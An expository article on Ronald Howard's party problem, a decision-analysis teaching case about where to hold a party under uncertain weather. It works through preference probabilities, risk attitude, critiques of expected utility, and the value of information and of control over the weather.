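# Ronald Howard's Party Problem: A Teaching Case in Decision Analysis

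## The party problem and its place in Howard's teaching

The party problem is a teaching exercise in decision analysis, the discipline of formally choosing among actions whose results are uncertain. A host is giving a party tomorrow and has to choose a place for it today. There are three alternatives: Outdoors, in the garden; Porch, a compromise that leaves the guests partly exposed to the weather; and Indoors. Tomorrow will bring either sun or rain, so there are six prospects. A prospect is an alternative together with what then happens, such as "porch, rain". Ronald Howard, an engineer who joined the Stanford faculty in 1965 and helped found decision analysis, taught the subject with this case, and his textbook devotes a chapter to it.

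The host's dollar values for the six prospects appear in Chávez and Shachter's *Decision Flexibility* (1995), a paper from the Stanford department that Howard helped to set up, and a course in Singapore uses the same figures:

| Alternative | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | $100 | $0 |
| Porch | $90 | $20 |
| Indoors | $40 | $50 |

Each figure is the dollar value the host places on a prospect, not a sum anyone pays, and the scale has its zero at the worst of the six, a garden party in the rain. The host values Indoors at 10 dollars less in sun than in rain because the host minds sitting inside while the sun shines on an empty garden. This difference usually needs explaining, since a roof works equally well in any weather. Another host might feel no such regret and could correctly write 50 in both columns.

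The host prefers Outdoors, then Porch, then Indoors if it is sunny, and the reverse if it rains. No alternative is best in both cases, so the host has to consider how likely rain is. Porch ranks second in both, so a host who knew the weather would never choose it, but it may be a good choice when the weather is uncertain.

### Howard and decision analysis

Howard (1934–2024) received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958 and taught there until he moved to Stanford. He began writing exercises as an undergraduate. He found the homework in a probability class too easy, and four of his colleagues recount in OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026) that he agreed with the professor to write problems and solutions for future classes instead of doing the standard assignments.

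Howard's subject in the early 1960s was statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. At a seminar for General Electric executives, according to OR/MS Today, a participant asked whether any of it could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said "Of course", then spent the night wondering how. According to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, he took a year to work out how to apply the theory to actual problems and announced the result at a conference in Boston in 1965. He considered calling it "decision engineering". Shachter and Derby, in their memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, explain that he preferred "decision analysis" because it carried no hint of manipulation.

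The distinction between a good decision and a good outcome is central to decision analysis. Suppose the host thinks sun is very likely, goes Outdoors, and gets rained on. The outcome is the worst of the six, but the decision was still good if the host considered the real alternatives, used the available information and chose according to the values in the table. A neighbour who shared those values and expected rain, but went Outdoors anyway and got sun, made a bad decision and enjoyed the best outcome. The distinction matters because the host controls the choice but not the weather. Ross Shachter, a colleague of Howard's, says in Stanford Engineering's *Ronald Howard, a seminal figure in the field of decision analysis* that many engineers learned from Howard to tell which things are choices and which are outside their control. A single outcome is also poor evidence of how well the host reasoned,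 because even if the chance of sun is 80%, one such party in five gets rained on.

People still judge decisions by their results. Chávez and Shachter imagine a planner who has to get a group of missionaries across a river with cannibals on both banks. The plan allows for a snapped oar and a sudden storm, but the boat springs a leak, everyone drowns, and critics call it a bad plan. The analyst's defence is that, beforehand, a leak seemed no more worth including than many other remote mishaps. That defence depends on whether the analyst had good reason to leave the leak out. A careless analyst can offer the same defence, which is a real weakness in practice of the distinction between good decisions and good outcomes, though not a reason to give it up.

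### The clairvoyant and the meaning of "rain"

The host must define "rain" precisely before judging how likely it is. Decision analysts check whether a definition is precise enough by imagining a clairvoyant, who truthfully answers any well-defined question of fact about the past or future but gives no advice. Chávez and Shachter explain that if you are betting on coin flips, the clairvoyant can tell you how the next coin will land but not whether you should be betting on horses instead. The clairvoyant also volunteers nothing. For open-ended questions, such as whether anything strange will happen on the next flip, Chávez and Shachter invent a second figure, the psychic. The host's analysis uses only questions for the clairvoyant, so it covers only the uncertainties somebody has thought to name.

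An event passes the clarity test if the clairvoyant could say whether it occurs without first asking what you meant. "Will it rain on the party?" fails because it doesn't specify whether to count a five-minute drizzle as the guests are leaving, or a noon storm that leaves the lawn soaked for guests who arrive at two. The clairvoyant could answer yes or no if asked whether at least one millimetre of rain will fall in a gauge on the host's lawn between two and six tomorrow afternoon. The host should choose the threshold and hours according to what would spoil the party, starting the period in the morning if wet grass is a concern.

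"Sun" needs the same care. The problem has only two kinds of weather, so "sun" has to cover everything that isn't rain, including a dry, grey afternoon, and the host may not think a garden party under heavy cloud is worth 100 dollars. The host can pick a figure that suits dry days in general or add a third kind of weather, which adds three prospects to the table. McNamee and Celona's handbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021), which acknowledges Howard's influence throughout, gives this check its own heading, "Passing the Clairvoyance Test".

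Unlike the clairvoyant, the host doesn't know whether it will rain and so needs probabilities. For Howard, a probability described a person's state of knowledge, not a property of the sky. OR/MS Today attributes this view to the influence of the physicist Edwin Jaynes and of Pierre-Simon Laplace, whom Howard learned French to read. On this view, the party problem has no correct probability of sun, and two hosts with different information can give different numbers. The published versions of the case also differ. Chávez and Shachter begin with a host who puts the chance of sun at 0.8, while the host in the Singapore course puts it at 0.4. Once money enters the problem, the value of the clairvoyant's answer also sets an upper limit on what any forecast can be worth to the host.

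### One case, many lessons

Howard taught largely by asking questions. *Ronald A. Howard, RIP*, written by a former student, recounts how the two first met when the student walked past an open office door. Howard began by asking about the drive to Stanford and whether the visitor would have paid a toll to use a special lane, which is a question about what a prospect is worth. INFORMS describes his courses as a mixture of lectures, experiment and Socratic dialogue, and reports that he believed teaching decision analysis should itself be a good conversation about a decision. The party problem suits this style because anyone in the room can say where they would hold the party, and try to explain why, before learning any of the mathematics.

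Howard and Abbas (2015) set out that teaching in order in *Foundations of Decision Analysis*. The first seven chapters cover preparation, including values, precise language, uncertainty and relevance. Chapter 8, "Rules of Actional Thought", gives the rules for choosing. Chapter 9, "The Party Problem", is the only one of the book's forty chapters named after a particular decision. Chapter 10 introduces a value measure, which for the party means dollars. The next four chapters cover risk attitude, sensitivity analysis, information gathering and decision diagrams (Howard and Abbas's name for influence diagrams, which show decisions, uncertainties and values as a graph). The first three of these topics can be put to the party's host as plain questions about whether being more nervous about losing would change the choice, how far the chance of sun would have to move to change it, and how much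 the host would pay to know the weather.

This order makes it easier for students to see the effect of each new idea. A student who has worked through six prospects by hand knows the answer and how it was reached. When the next lesson changes only the chance of sun, any change in the answer must come from that. A new case each time would bring new facts to absorb, and the new idea could easily get lost among them. The drawback is that the student is given the alternatives, the weather and the values, and so skips the part of the work that *Decision Theory with the Magic Parts Highlighted* calls magic.

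Howard also makes the less obvious choice of solving the problem before introducing money. To pick a place for the party, the host needs a probability for sun, a ranking of the six prospects and a preference probability for each. To find a prospect's preference probability, the host imagines a gamble that yields either the best prospect or the worst, and decides what chance of the best would make the gamble exactly as good as the prospect. None of this involves dollars. Students who learn the method this way are less likely to mistake it for a branch of accounting, and can see that it applies to decisions where a price would be awkward or offensive.

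One of K. L. Poh's exercises for his Singapore course shows that preference probabilities can settle a decision but not the value of information. Roy, a patient, must choose between surgery, chemotherapy and playing golf, with prospects that range from two good years to immediate death. *Solutions to Chapter 4 Exercises* (2025) uses only Roy's preference probabilities to show that he should play golf. The next part asks about the value of information, which nobody can calculate because Roy has put no dollar values on his prospects. Similarly, the host in the party problem can choose a place without dollar values but needs them to calculate what a forecast is worth.

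### Where the case came from and who carried it on

The origin of the party problem is undocumented, and Howard's colleagues do not date it in their tributes. A very similar problem was in print by July 1964, when John F. Magee introduced decision trees to business readers in *Decision Trees for Decision-Making*, published in Harvard Business Review. In his example, it is an overcast Saturday morning and 75 people are coming for cocktails. The garden would be more pleasant than the house, which is not large, but rain would ruin the refreshments. Unlike Howard's version, Magee's has no porch. Howard was teaching decision theory at General Electric that year. The similarity alone does not show whether he took the example from Magee, Magee heard it from someone in Howard's circle, or both drew on a common stock of classroom examples, though all three are possible.

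The version with a porch and the six dollar values was in print by 1995, when Chávez and Shachter called it "a canonical problem from decision analysis", so it had presumably been in use for years. They used it to measure how flexible a decision is. Their host puts the chance of sun at 0.8, which makes Outdoors the best alternative, with an expected value (the average of its two dollar values, weighted by their probabilities) of 80 dollars. They then let the probability of sun range from 0 to 1, treat every probability as equally likely, and calculate how far each alternative falls short of the best one on average. Porch falls short by 7.29 dollars, Outdoors by 12.74 and Indoors by 17.30. (The figure for Outdoors should be 12.29, but the error doesn't change the order.) Porch is therefore the most flexible alternative, even though this host should choose Outdoors. This is less surprising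 than it first looks, because averaging over all probabilities in this way ranks the alternatives exactly as an even chance of sun would, and with an even chance Porch is worth 55 dollars, against 50 for Outdoors and 45 for Indoors.

David Heckerman, a machine-learning researcher whose doctorate Howard supervised, simplifies the case further. His version in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) leaves out the porch and makes an indoor party equally good in sun and in rain, which also removes the host's regret at missing the sunshine. With the numbers he chooses, Indoors scores 0.8 and Outdoors 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The host now chooses between a sure result and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. Analysts pose the same kind of choice to find out how much someone values a prospect, so Heckerman can use the party both to illustrate a decision and to introduce the theory behind it. He later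 adds a weather forecast that the host can check before choosing.

Poh keeps all six prospects, names the host Kim, and specifies her attitude to risk. Kim gives sun only a 0.4 chance, and her best choice is Indoors. In *Decision Modeling and Analysis using DPL Software*, a laboratory sheet for his course, students enter her problem into a commercial program and then vary it. They work out what Kim should pay a clairvoyant, what she should pay for one use of a magic machine that controls the weather, and whether to hire a rain detector that is right 80% of the time and costs 12 dollars. *Solutions to Chapter 4 Exercises* applies her preference probabilities for sums of money, such as 0.67 for 50 dollars and 0.89 for 80, to a deal unrelated to the party. The deal pays 50 dollars with probability one third and 80 otherwise, and is worth about 70 dollars to her. Her preference probabilities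 describe her own attitude to money, so they apply to any deal in the same range of money.

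## Choosing a location: rules, decision tree and risk attitude

Howard taught that five rules, which he called the rules of actional thought, are enough to settle any decision: probability, order, equivalence, substitution and choice. Kim, the host in Poh's version of the party problem, can apply them in that order to reduce each location to a single number, then pick the location with the largest number.

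### Applying the five rules

Under the probability rule, Kim must assign consistent probabilities to every uncertainty that matters to her decision, which here is only the weather. In Poh's laboratory sheet, *IE5203 Decision Analysis Lab II*, Kim gives sun a probability of 0.4, so she must give rain 0.6. Heckerman describes a method for a host who struggles to name a number. The host pictures a wheel of fortune with part of its face shaded, then adjusts the shaded part until a spin seems as likely to stop there as tomorrow is to be sunny.

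The order rule requires a ranking of the prospects without cycles, though ties are allowed. Kim ranks a sunny garden first, then a sunny porch, indoors in rain, indoors in sun, a wet porch and a wet garden. The usual argument against cycles, which Heckerman repeats, is that a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. This argument is a good reason not to act on cyclic preferences but a weaker reason to think nobody has them, since a host who does can decline to trade.

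A ranking doesn't show how much better one prospect is than the next, so Kim needs the equivalence rule, which requires a preference probability for every prospect. Hers is 0.95 for a sunny porch, meaning she would swap a sunny porch for a gamble with a 95% chance of a sunny garden and a 5% chance of a wet one, and would also swap back. Vaniver's *5 Axioms of Decision Making* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong that restates Howard's rules, recommends checking the swap in both directions because people get attached to what they already have.

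Some of Vaniver's readers objected to this rule. One thought some things might be so valuable that even a tiny risk of losing them would not be worth taking to get one's preference between chicken and cake. Vaniver answered that people who say they reject such trades still make them, and another reader pointed out that going to the shop for cake slightly raises the risk of dying in a car crash. I don't see this difficulty in Kim's problem, because the worst outcome is a party on a wet lawn.

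The substitution rule requires Kim to be willing to replace any prospect in her problem with the gamble she judged equivalent to it. Vaniver calls this rule "do you really mean it?" If she chooses the porch, she has a 0.4 chance of sun, which she treats as a 0.95 chance of the best prospect, and a 0.6 chance of rain, which she treats as a 0.32 chance of the best prospect. Her overall chance of the best prospect is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.32, or about 0.57.

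That addition requires Kim to care only about her overall chance of the best prospect, and not about how many stages of luck lead to it. Heckerman lists this as a separate property and gives Howard's name for it, "no fun in gambling". Vaniver treats it as a second use of the probability rule. A host who enjoys suspense for its own sake would violate this requirement, unless the prospects themselves included the suspense.

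After the substitutions, all three locations offer the same two prospects in different proportions:

| Alternative | Preference probability if sun (0.4) | Preference probability if rain (0.6) | Equivalent chance of the best prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Porch | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Indoors | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Under the choice rule, a person choosing between two deals with the same two prospects must take the one with the higher chance of the better prospect. Kim therefore holds the party indoors. The 0.63 measures how good the indoor party is to her, on a scale from the worst prospect to the best. It is not her actual chance of a sunny garden party, which is zero if she holds the party indoors.

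A decision tree is a diagram of the same calculation. A square at the left has a branch for each location, and each branch leads to a circle that splits into sun and rain. Kim works backwards from the six prospects at the right. Vaniver points out that every step is local, so Kim can evaluate the porch without looking at any other part of the tree. The method therefore works for much larger problems, until there are too many branches to compute.

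Nobody can tell a preference probability of 0.32 from one of 0.33 by introspection, but Kim doesn't need that much precision. She would have to raise her figure for a wet porch from 0.32 to about 0.42 before the porch matched Indoors. Raising her figure for a sunny porch would never be enough, because even the maximum of 1 would bring the porch's overall figure to only 0.59.

### From preference probabilities to dollars

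Kim has now chosen a location without using money. To say how much better Indoors is, she needs her dollar values for the six prospects and a u-curve, Howard's name for a utility function over money. Poh gives her this one:

u(x) = (4/3)(1 − 2^(−x/50))

The curve runs from 0 at zero dollars to 1 at 100 dollars and reproduces the preference probabilities above to two decimal places. It rises by 0.67 over the first 50 dollars and by only 0.33 over the next 50. This flattening means that Kim is averse to risk. A fair coin toss between nothing and 100 dollars is worth about 34 dollars to her, although its average payoff is 50 dollars.

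This 34 dollars is her certain equivalent for the coin toss, the sure sum she finds exactly as good. To find the certain equivalent of any deal, she calculates its expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' u-values weighted by their probabilities, and then finds the sum with that u-value. In *Solutions to Chapter 4 Exercises*, Poh reads this sum off a table, but solving the equation for x also gives it, as x = −50 log₂(1 − 3u/4). For the porch, u is about 0.574, and using the unrounded value gives x = 40.60 dollars.

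A risk-neutral host has a straight line for a u-curve, so the certain equivalent is just the expected dollar value. Suppose such a host has Kim's dollar values and also gives sun a 0.4 chance:

| Alternative | Kim's certain equivalent | Risk-neutral host's certain equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | $25.73 | $40 |
| Porch | $40.60 | $48 |
| Indoors | $45.83 | $46 |

The risk-neutral host chooses the porch. The two hosts agree about the weather and about what every prospect is worth, so they choose differently only because their attitudes to risk differ. Kim's risk aversion lowers the value of the indoor party to her by only $0.17, since its outcomes are $40 and $50, but lowers the value of the porch party by $7.40, since its outcomes are $90 and $20.

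Kim's curve also has what Howard called the delta property, which means that adding the same sum to every outcome of a deal raises her certain equivalent by that sum. This holds because adding d dollars to every outcome multiplies each term 2^(−x/50) by 2^(−d/50), and converting back to dollars turns that factor into an extra d. Only straight-line and exponential u-curves have this property.

A host without this property may move the party because of a gift. A third host has the same dollar values, but a u-curve equal to the square root of money. With sun at 0.4, this host values Indoors at 45.87 dollars and the porch at 41.96, and so chooses Indoors. If an aunt sends the host 100 dollars to keep whatever happens, the porch becomes worth 146.08 and Indoors 145.96, so the party moves to the porch. Such a gift would never change Kim's choice. Her behaviour seems sensible for small sums, and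 it makes a forecast easy to price because a fee reduces every outcome by the same amount. For large sums the square-root host is more believable, because people usually become more willing to take a 100-dollar risk as they get richer.

### When the answer changes

Kim's best choice may change if she becomes more confident of sun. If p is her probability of sun, her expected utility is p for Outdoors, 0.32 + 0.63p for Porch and 0.67 − 0.10p for Indoors. Plotted against p, these are three straight lines, and she should choose whichever is highest at her value of p. The risk-neutral host can draw the same kind of graph in dollars.

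| Host | Indoors is best | Porch is best | Outdoors is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | p below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.87 | above 0.87 |
| Risk-neutral host | p below 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.667 | above 0.667 |

(Kim's limits come from the unrounded curve. With two-decimal preference probabilities, her first switch comes at 0.48.)

The two hosts disagree only when the chance of sun lies between 0.375 and 0.47 or between 0.667 and 0.87. Poh's 0.4 falls in the lower range, so it is a good number for teaching risk attitude. Poh also asks students about a chance of 0.35, at which both hosts go indoors. Chávez and Shachter's 0.8 falls in the upper range, so Kim would use the porch while the risk-neutral host would use the garden. Whether a compromise like the porch is cautious depends on the alternative. It is the bolder choice at 0.4, where the alternative is indoors, and the more cautious one at 0.8, where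 the alternative is the garden.

Poh also has students vary Kim's aversion to risk. An exponential utility curve can be written with the term e^(−x/R), where R is the person's risk tolerance in dollars, and a larger R brings the curve closer to a straight line. Kim's R is about 72, which means she would be indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss to win 69 dollars or lose 35. With the probability of sun still at 0.4, she should choose the porch once R exceeds about 282 dollars, which includes the 500 dollars Poh asks about.

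A host with an R of 282 would be indifferent between taking and refusing a coin toss to win about 272 dollars or lose 136. Many people with ordinary savings should be willing to take that bet, and if they shared Kim's other numbers, they should choose the porch. Kim is very risk-averse for sums this small. That makes the lesson easy to see, but it doesn't mean Indoors is the sensible choice for most hosts.

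### The dispute over expected utility

Anyone who follows the five rules chooses the alternative with the highest expected utility, but many people don't choose this way. The best-known evidence is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a sure $1 million to a deal with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

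No u-curve permits both preferences. If receiving nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.10 × u(5 million) is greater than 0.11 × u(1 million). Subtracting the 89% chance of a million that both deals in the second preference share shows that it implies the reverse.

Howard defended the rules as norms that a person may adopt, not as descriptions of how people behave. His *Decision Analysis* (1988) calls this distinction central and resists attempts to compromise on it. *The 5 Rules of Actional Thought*, from the consulting firm SDG, also presents the rules as normative, and Vaniver tells doubtful readers that they will be better off following the rules but must choose to. This is a sound reply to evidence about behaviour, because people's mistakes in long division are no reason to change the rules of arithmetic, and there would be little reason to teach the rules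 if everyone already followed them.

The defence does not answer a critic who understands the rules and thinks one of them is wrong. *In Praise of the Old Time Religion* (Howard, 1992) describes such a critic. Howard had believed that people in his field generally agreed on its foundations, until a prominent theorist said he would reject one of its accepted norms in some of his own decisions. Howard dates what he calls his "militancy" to that conversation.

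The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out a detailed alternative to expected utility theory. One motive for it is that a bending u-curve can hide two different attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to give both the same kind of curve. In Kim's case, it can't distinguish a host who values the second 50 dollars less than the first from one who values every dollar equally but hates to risk a disaster.

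A second motive is that a u-curve that fits modest caution about small bets can imply absurd caution about larger ones. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if a person who maximises expected utility would refuse, at every level of wealth, a coin toss to lose 100 dollars or win 110, that person must also refuse a coin toss that risks 1,000 dollars, however large the prize. Kim's curve implies even more caution. It never rises above 4/3, so she would refuse a coin toss that might cost her 50 dollars even if the prize were a million. An analyst can reply that her curve is meant only for sums like those at stake in the party, and Howard and Abbas cover other curves later in their textbook, including the logarithmic one. That answers the objection to Kim's curve, but Rabin's result applies to u-curves of every shape.

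Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, puts the caution somewhere else. A host starts with the worst outcome of an alternative and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose a host values every dollar equally and weights a chance p as p squared:

- Outdoors scores 0 + 0.4² × 100 = 16.
- Porch scores 20 + 0.4² × 70 = 31.2.
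- Indoors scores 40 + 0.6² × 10 = 43.6. (Rain is the better outcome here, so the weight uses 0.6.)

This host has the same straight-line values as the risk-neutral host but, like Kim, chooses indoors. Someone who knew only that Kim held her party indoors therefore couldn't tell which theory described her.

The two theories differ on the substitution rule. The risk-weighted host finds a sure 50 dollars as good as a 0.707 chance of 100, because 0.707 squared is 0.5, and a sure 40 as good as a 0.632 chance of 100. Replacing the indoor party's two outcomes with these gambles gives a 0.677 chance of 100 dollars, which the host values at 45.9, whereas the direct calculation gave 43.6. The host can't accept both values for the same party, so must reject the substitution rule.

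Rejecting it can lead the host to make a plan and later want to abandon it. Suppose the host has a 0.6 chance of receiving 50 dollars, and otherwise chooses between a sure 50 and a 0.75 chance of 100. Beforehand, the risk-weighted host plans to take the sure 50, because that plan scores 50 and the plan to gamble scores 45. But if the choice arises, the gamble alone scores 56.25, so the host now prefers it to the sure 50. Kim would plan to gamble and still want to when the choice arose, because the 0.75 chance exceeds her threshold of 0.67. She can also solve each part of a tree separately, whereas the risk-weighted host has to consider the rest of the tree.

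This kind of inconsistency is the most widely discussed objection to theories like Buchak's. Their defenders either deny that the theories lead to it or argue that it is acceptable. A host could, for example, make a plan and stick to it. I don't think the objection shows that such a host is irrational, but it does give someone who wants a usable method a good reason to adopt Howard's rules.

Other defenders of expected utility try to fit the awkward preferences into the theory instead. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can, which Buchak disputes. A common way to do this is to describe the outcomes more fully. In Allais's second choice, a person who gambles and gets nothing also regrets giving up a sure million, and "nothing, with regret" may be worse than plain nothing. Kim's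 dollar values already include an adjustment like this, since she values an indoor party at 10 dollars less if the weather is sunny. But if an analyst may add regret wherever a choice looks inconsistent, any choice can be made to fit the rules, and they no longer exclude anything. Kim avoids this problem by setting a dollar value on her regret before she chooses.

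## What it is worth to know or change the weather

The value of clairvoyance on the weather is the most Kim should pay to learn, before she chooses a location, whether tomorrow will be sunny. *Agent Incentives* (2021), a paper on causal diagrams of decisions, credits Howard with first defining the value of information, in 1966. Under his definition, the value of a fact depends on the decision being made, so the same weather report can be worth 20 dollars to Kim and nothing to a neighbour who is staying in whatever the weather.

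### The clairvoyant's price

To find the price, Kim redraws her tree so that the weather comes first and the choice of location second. The clairvoyant is never wrong, so her chance of hearing "sun" is 0.4, the same chance she gives to sun itself. She goes outdoors if she hears "sun", which is worth 100 dollars to her, and indoors if she hears "rain", which is worth 50. Free clairvoyance is therefore a deal with a 0.4 chance of 100 dollars and a 0.6 chance of 50. Its expected utility is 0.8, and its certain equivalent is 66.10 dollars.

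Without the clairvoyant, her best choice was Indoors, worth 45.83 dollars. Free clairvoyance would add 20.26 dollars before rounding, so this is the most she should pay for it. For the risk-neutral host, the party is worth 70 dollars with free clairvoyance and 48 dollars on the porch without it, so the limit is 22 dollars.

Kim can subtract because, under the delta property, a fee lowers her certain equivalent by exactly the fee. For this reason, Shachter and Heckerman (2010) use only straight-line and exponential u-curves in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*.

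Other hosts have to subtract the fee from the outcomes before solving the tree. *Solutions to Chapter 6 Exercises* (2025), from Poh's course, does this for Paulina, whose utility is proportional to the square of her wealth. To decide whether she should pay 15 dollars for clairvoyance, the solution subtracts 15 dollars from every outcome, solves the tree again and checks that her expected utility is higher than without the information. To find the most she should pay, she would raise the fee until the two expected utilities were equal.

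For the host with the square-root u-curve, subtracting certain equivalents gives a price of $22.07 for clairvoyance, but the fee that leaves this host no better or worse off is $21.18. If the same host already had free clairvoyance, they would want $22.03 to give it up, so their buying and selling prices also differ, whereas Kim's two prices are equal.

It is tempting to conclude that cautious people pay less for information, since Kim pays less than the risk-neutral host. This is true at Poh's 0.4 chance of sun but not at most others:

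| Chance of sun | Value of clairvoyance to Kim | Value to the risk-neutral host |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $9.71 | $12.00 |
| 0.4 | $20.26 | $22.00 |
| 0.6 | $22.10 | $18.00 |
| 0.8 | $17.30 | $10.00 |

Kim has to pay the clairvoyant before she hears the answer, so she is still buying a gamble between 100 and 50 dollars. If the chance of sun is 0.4, she would otherwise hold the party indoors and get 40 or 50 dollars with little risk, so the clairvoyant offers her a better but riskier deal. If the chance is 0.8, she would otherwise choose the porch, where rain would leave her with 20 dollars, and the clairvoyant raises her worst outcome to 50. She would pay more than the risk-neutral host whenever the chance of sun is above about 0.42.

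The table also shows that Kim's uncertainty about the weather doesn't by itself determine what she would pay for clairvoyance. She is as unsure at a 0.2 chance of sun as at 0.8, but would pay 7.59 dollars more at 0.8. Clairvoyance is worth most to her, about 24 dollars, at a 0.47 chance of sun, where she values Indoors and Porch equally.

Information that can't change a choice is worth nothing, so its value depends on when it arrives. In *Solutions to Chapter 4 Exercises*, Jeanne, who is risk-neutral, faces two choices in a row and would pay $47.50 to learn about one uncertainty before the first. If she could learn it only between the two, she should pay at most $1.20. Rex, who faces the same decision tree but is slightly risk-averse, should pay nothing for the later information, because he would make the same choices either way. Similarly, an equally accurate forecast may be much less useful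 to Kim if it arrives after she has hired a marquee.

An influence diagram can sometimes show that information is worthless before anyone assigns probabilities or payoffs. *Agent Incentives* proves that the known graphical test for this can't be improved. If the test doesn't rule out that the information has positive value, then it does have positive value for some set of probabilities and payoffs on that diagram.

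### A rain detector that makes mistakes

No forecast can be worth more to Kim than the clairvoyant's answer. In Poh's laboratory sheet, *Decision Modeling and Analysis using DPL Software*, she has the option of a 12-dollar rain detector that indicates sun on 80% of sunny days and rain on 80% of rainy days.

Kim first works out how likely each report is. The detector will correctly report sun with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and wrongly report it with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the chance of a "sun" report is 0.44 and the chance of a "rain" report is 0.56. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a "sun" report is right is 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. By the same method, a "rain" report lowers the chance of sun to 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14.

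| Report | Chance of report | Chance of sun after it | Kim's best location | Certain equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sun" | 0.44 | 0.73 | Porch | $63.35 |
| "Rain" | 0.56 | 0.14 | Indoors | $48.48 |

If the detector reports sun, Kim holds the party on the porch, which she would never use if she knew the weather. She would choose the garden only if the chance of sun were above 0.87, and the detector would have to be right about 91% of the time for its report to raise the chance that high. The risk-neutral host chooses the garden after the same report.

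To value the detector, Kim averages the utilities of the two rows, not their dollar figures, and converts the result back to dollars. With a free detector, her certain equivalent is $54.65, $8.82 more than without it. She should refuse the detector at $12 and buy it at $6, a price that also appears in the laboratory sheet. The risk-neutral host would pay up to $11.20, so he or she should also refuse it at $12.

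An 80% detector is thus worth less than half as much to Kim as a perfect one. One that is right between about 43% and 57% of the time is worth nothing to her, because she would stay indoors whatever it reported. But a detector that is right only 25% of the time is worth about 7 dollars, as much as one that is right 75% of the time, because she can assume the opposite of what it reports. The laboratory sheet has a question about this case, which is a good check on whether students understand that information is valuable because it changes the probabilities.

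Kim also can't find the value of two sources of information together by adding what she would pay for each alone. Once the clairvoyant has told her the weather, she has no use for the detector. *Solutions to Chapter 4 Exercises* has a subtler case, in which a risk-neutral investor called Al would pay $186 to know how stock A will do and $228 to know about stock B, but only $228 to know about both. Whether his investment makes or loses money depends entirely on B, so knowing about A helps him only because the two stocks tend to move together.

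### Keeping the choice open

Sometimes a host can choose a plan now and change it when a forecast arrives. Chávez and Shachter wanted to measure how well an alternative accommodates such news, and they call an alternative "brittle" if it does so poorly.

Their first measure of brittleness adds nothing to ordinary decision analysis. It is the average amount by which an alternative falls short of what the host would have got by knowing the weather. For the risk-neutral host at a 0.4 chance of sun, knowing the weather gives 70 dollars on average, so Outdoors falls short by 30 dollars, Porch by 22 and Indoors by 24. Because the measure subtracts each alternative's expected value from the same 70 dollars, the least brittle alternative is always the one with the highest expected value. Its shortfall, here 22 dollars, is the value of clairvoyance.

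The paper's second measure compares each location with the best one at every possible probability of sun and averages the shortfalls. By this measure, Porch is the least brittle alternative. The paper also gives a version that compares each location with free clairvoyance, which yields 75 dollars on average. The average shortfalls are then 20 dollars for Porch, 25 for Outdoors and 30 for Indoors, so the order is unchanged.

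Neither version uses the host's own probability of sun, which is 0.8 in the paper's example. The measure is therefore a reasonable guide for a host who completely distrusts their probability, but a host with good grounds for 0.8 shouldn't move the party to the porch because of it.

Chávez and Shachter's last example is more useful because it includes an actual forecast and the cost of changing plans. The host can commit to Outdoors or Indoors today, or set up on the porch and decide tomorrow after hearing a meteorologist's report. The report costs 1 dollar, and moving the tables costs 5. Chávez and Shachter put "the probability of rain at .7", but they must mean sun, because they give Outdoors an expected value of 70 dollars and call it the best commitment. With a 0.7 chance of rain, Outdoors would be worth only 30 dollars.

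The meteorologist is right 90% of the time. The paper describes this as the chance that a report comes true, but its arithmetic uses 0.9 as the chance of a correct report in each kind of weather. Under the second meaning, a "sun" report raises the chance of sun to 0.95 and the host moves to the garden, while a "rain" report raises the chance of rain to 0.79 and the host moves indoors. After paying the 6 dollars, the host gets 73.30 dollars on average (the paper has 72.9), about 3 dollars more than from committing to Outdoors.

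In this plan, the host never holds the party on the porch. The host moves the tables whichever report comes, so the porch is useful only for postponing the decision. If the tables could stay in the garage until the forecast arrived, the same plan would be worth 5 dollars more. Kim would gain more from being able to move than the risk-neutral host would. With the same 0.7 chance of sun, the plan is worth about 6 dollars more to her than staying on the porch whatever happens.

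### Paying a wizard for sunshine

The laboratory sheet also offers Kim a machine that can set the weather. The most she should pay for it is what decision analysts call the value of control, and they sometimes imagine a wizard instead of a machine. With sun guaranteed, she would hold the party outdoors, which is worth 100 dollars to her. Her best choice without the machine is worth 45.83 dollars, so she should pay up to 54.17 dollars for it.

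Kim would pay the wizard much more than the $20.26 she would pay the clairvoyant, who can only warn her about rain. She would also pay more than the risk-neutral host, who would pay at most $52, because the wizard removes all her risk as well as improving the party.

A machine that works 80% of the time and otherwise has no effect would raise the chance of sun to 0.88. That is just enough for Kim to choose the outdoor party, and the machine would be worth about 32 dollars to her. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, treat information and control as two ways of intervening in a decision. They warn that a perfect intervention can be very valuable when a somewhat imperfect one is not. An analyst who values only the clairvoyant and the wizard may therefore recommend a forecast or a machine that isn't worth buying.

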